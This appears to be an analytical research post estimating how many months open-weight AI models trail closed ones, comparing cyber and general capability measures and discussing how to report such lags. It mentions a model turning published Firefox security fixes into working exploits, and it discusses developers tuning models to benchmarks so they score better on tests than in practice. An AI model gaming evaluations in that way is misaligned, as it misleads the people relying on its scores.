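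Another cyber estimate falls in between. Lyptus Research measured time horizons on 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in general ability. It found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as those open models could handle, and that closed models' time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore log<sub>2</sub>(1.74) × 5.5 = 4.4 months. If closed models instead doubled their time horizon every four months, as scaling01 estimates, the same ratio would give a lag of 3.2 months.

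Mozilla also estimates that open models double their time horizon every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, whereas the lines fitted to ECI scores show the lag growing. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has called the report partly advocacy. But the fit uses METR's data, so others can check it.

The most recent estimate is from 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days (3.1 months) behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days (5.8 months) behind. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had extended a trend in the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that same day. Dborin didn't trust the forecast. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed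 flat at just under five months.

### Which explanations fit which differences

Open-weight models may be little or no further behind on cyber and furniture than in general. Epoch AI's figures are six to seven months for cyber and furniture and four months in general, but the four-month figure uses a lenient rule for ties. A strict comparison for the same months gives six, so the matching rule alone can explain the difference.

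The Artificial Analysis index gives much shorter lags than the ECI. GLM-5.2's lag is 3.4 months on the index and 6.9 on the ECI, and K3's is 1.2 and 4.4. The look-up rule can't explain the difference, because all four lags use the same one. A three-point margin for ties would reduce GLM-5.2's ECI lag only to 6.2 months, and reducing it to 3.4 would take a margin of at least 4.2 points. Error in GLM-5.2's ECI score isn't enough to explain the difference either. The score's 90% interval runs from 150.2 to 154.0, which gives lags between 8.3 and 6.2 months if the closed models' scores are exact.

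Saturation is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the index as a whole, because GLM-5.2 and K3 scored only 51 and 57 out of 100. The remaining explanation is the choice of tests. The Artificial Analysis index gave most of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so a developer strong in those areas will look closer to the frontier on that index than on the ECI. Dborin's results fit this, since much of the total improvement he found was in coding.

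A developer can score well in an area because its models are skilled or because it tuned them to the tests. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi believes K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice. He notes that its preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend, as one would expect if the model were no breakthrough. But Epoch's later score for K3 is 2.6 points above the trend line fitted from DeepSeek-V3 onward, which makes his argument weaker than it was in July.

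K3's results on private tests point to uneven skill. It was 1.2 months behind on AA-Briefcase and more than seven months behind on FrontierMath. Moonshot couldn't have trained K3 on the questions in AA-Briefcase, although it could have used similar office work. Tuning is a better explanation for GLM-5.2's coding results. GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.7 on a public benchmark and well below Opus 4.6 on a private one, although the two benchmarks test different kinds of work.

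CAISI's two scales give GLM-5.2 lags of 4.3 months on cyber and 6.2 months overall. Saturation would make the overall lag the shorter one, because the overall scale includes nearly saturated mathematics and science tests, which make models look more alike. Uneven skill could explain the difference. A small error could too, because GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the two models that GLM-5.2 matched, are only 1.7 points apart on the ECI but were released eight weeks apart.

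Differences in harness can change scores greatly without changing the lag much. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals ten months of progress. If an evaluator gave the larger budget to only one side, the lag would be meaningless. But AISI gave every model the same budget, and GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models when AISI raised that budget.

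Smaller inconsistencies are easy to miss. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24.4% in the joint evaluation later that month. The difference is more than three times the standard error of the first score, so analysts shouldn't take the follower's score from one evaluation and the leader's from the other.

Poor hosting can add to the measured lag of open-weight models on private tests. *How far behind are open models* raises this possibility but notes that METR, Epoch and the developers of WeirdML choose outside hosts carefully. Hosting can't explain GLM-5.2's low score on PortBench, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers.

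The difference between AISI's narrow tasks and its ranges could plausibly come from weakness on long tasks or from a single step that GLM-5.2 couldn't pass. Tuning is a less convincing explanation, because Z.ai would have had to tune GLM-5.2 to one set of AISI's tests and not the other. Saturation is also unconvincing, since GLM-5.2 was far from completing The Last Ones. Uneven skill can fit almost any pair of results after the fact, so it needs confirmation from other tests of the same ability. AISI could look for that confirmation by running K3 and later open-weight models on several ranges and recording the step at which each one stopped.

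### Which lag to report

scaling01 favours one overall figure from a fitted scale such as the ECI, which avoids hand-picked weights. A single figure is also easy to follow over time. Its weakness is that it can mislead people about the ability they care about. The ECI puts GLM-5.2 6.9 months behind, but two institutes put it 4.3 months behind on cyber. A defender who relied on the overall figure would have expected 2.6 months more to prepare than the cyber results suggest.

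Publishing a lag for every domain avoids this problem but makes each figure less certain. Suppose a follower is exactly five months behind on all 18 of Dborin's benchmarks, and each measured lag has an independent error with a standard deviation of two months. On average, the shortest of the 18 measured lags would be 1.4 months and the longest 8.6. By picking one benchmark, someone could describe the follower as almost level or far behind, even though its true lag is the same on all of them.

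Analysts can reduce this noise by moving each domain's estimated lag towards the overall lag. If true lags vary between domains with a standard deviation of τ months and a domain's estimate has a standard error of *e* months, the estimate should get a weight of τ²/(τ² + *e*²) and the overall lag the rest. Suppose the overall lag is six months, a small test in one domain gives two months, τ = 1.5 and *e* = 2. The domain estimate then gets a weight of 0.36, and the combined lag is 4.6 months. With many good tests, *e* is small and the domain estimate gets almost all the weight.

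A third approach is to report only the lag that a particular decision depends on, as AISI did for cyber defenders. Companies that buy AI face a similar choice, and Krikorian argues that whether to pay for a closed model depends on the job rather than on the organisation as a whole.

Even one domain may be too broad. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A browser developer deciding how quickly to send out updates needs to know when open-weight models could first do this, and an average over fifteen cyber benchmarks won't provide that date.

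Decisions about risk should rely mainly on the lag in the relevant domain, with the overall lag as a check. When good tests of the same ability disagree, defenders are safer planning around the shorter lag, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. A buyer doesn't have this reason to prefer the shorter lag and can test both models on its own work.

A reported lag is much easier to interpret when the analyst names the test and the matched model. CAISI does this when it describes GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. AISI's range would be clearer if it also said that GLM-5.2 was level with a 4.3-month-old model on short cyber tasks and with a 6.7-month-old model on long simulated attacks.
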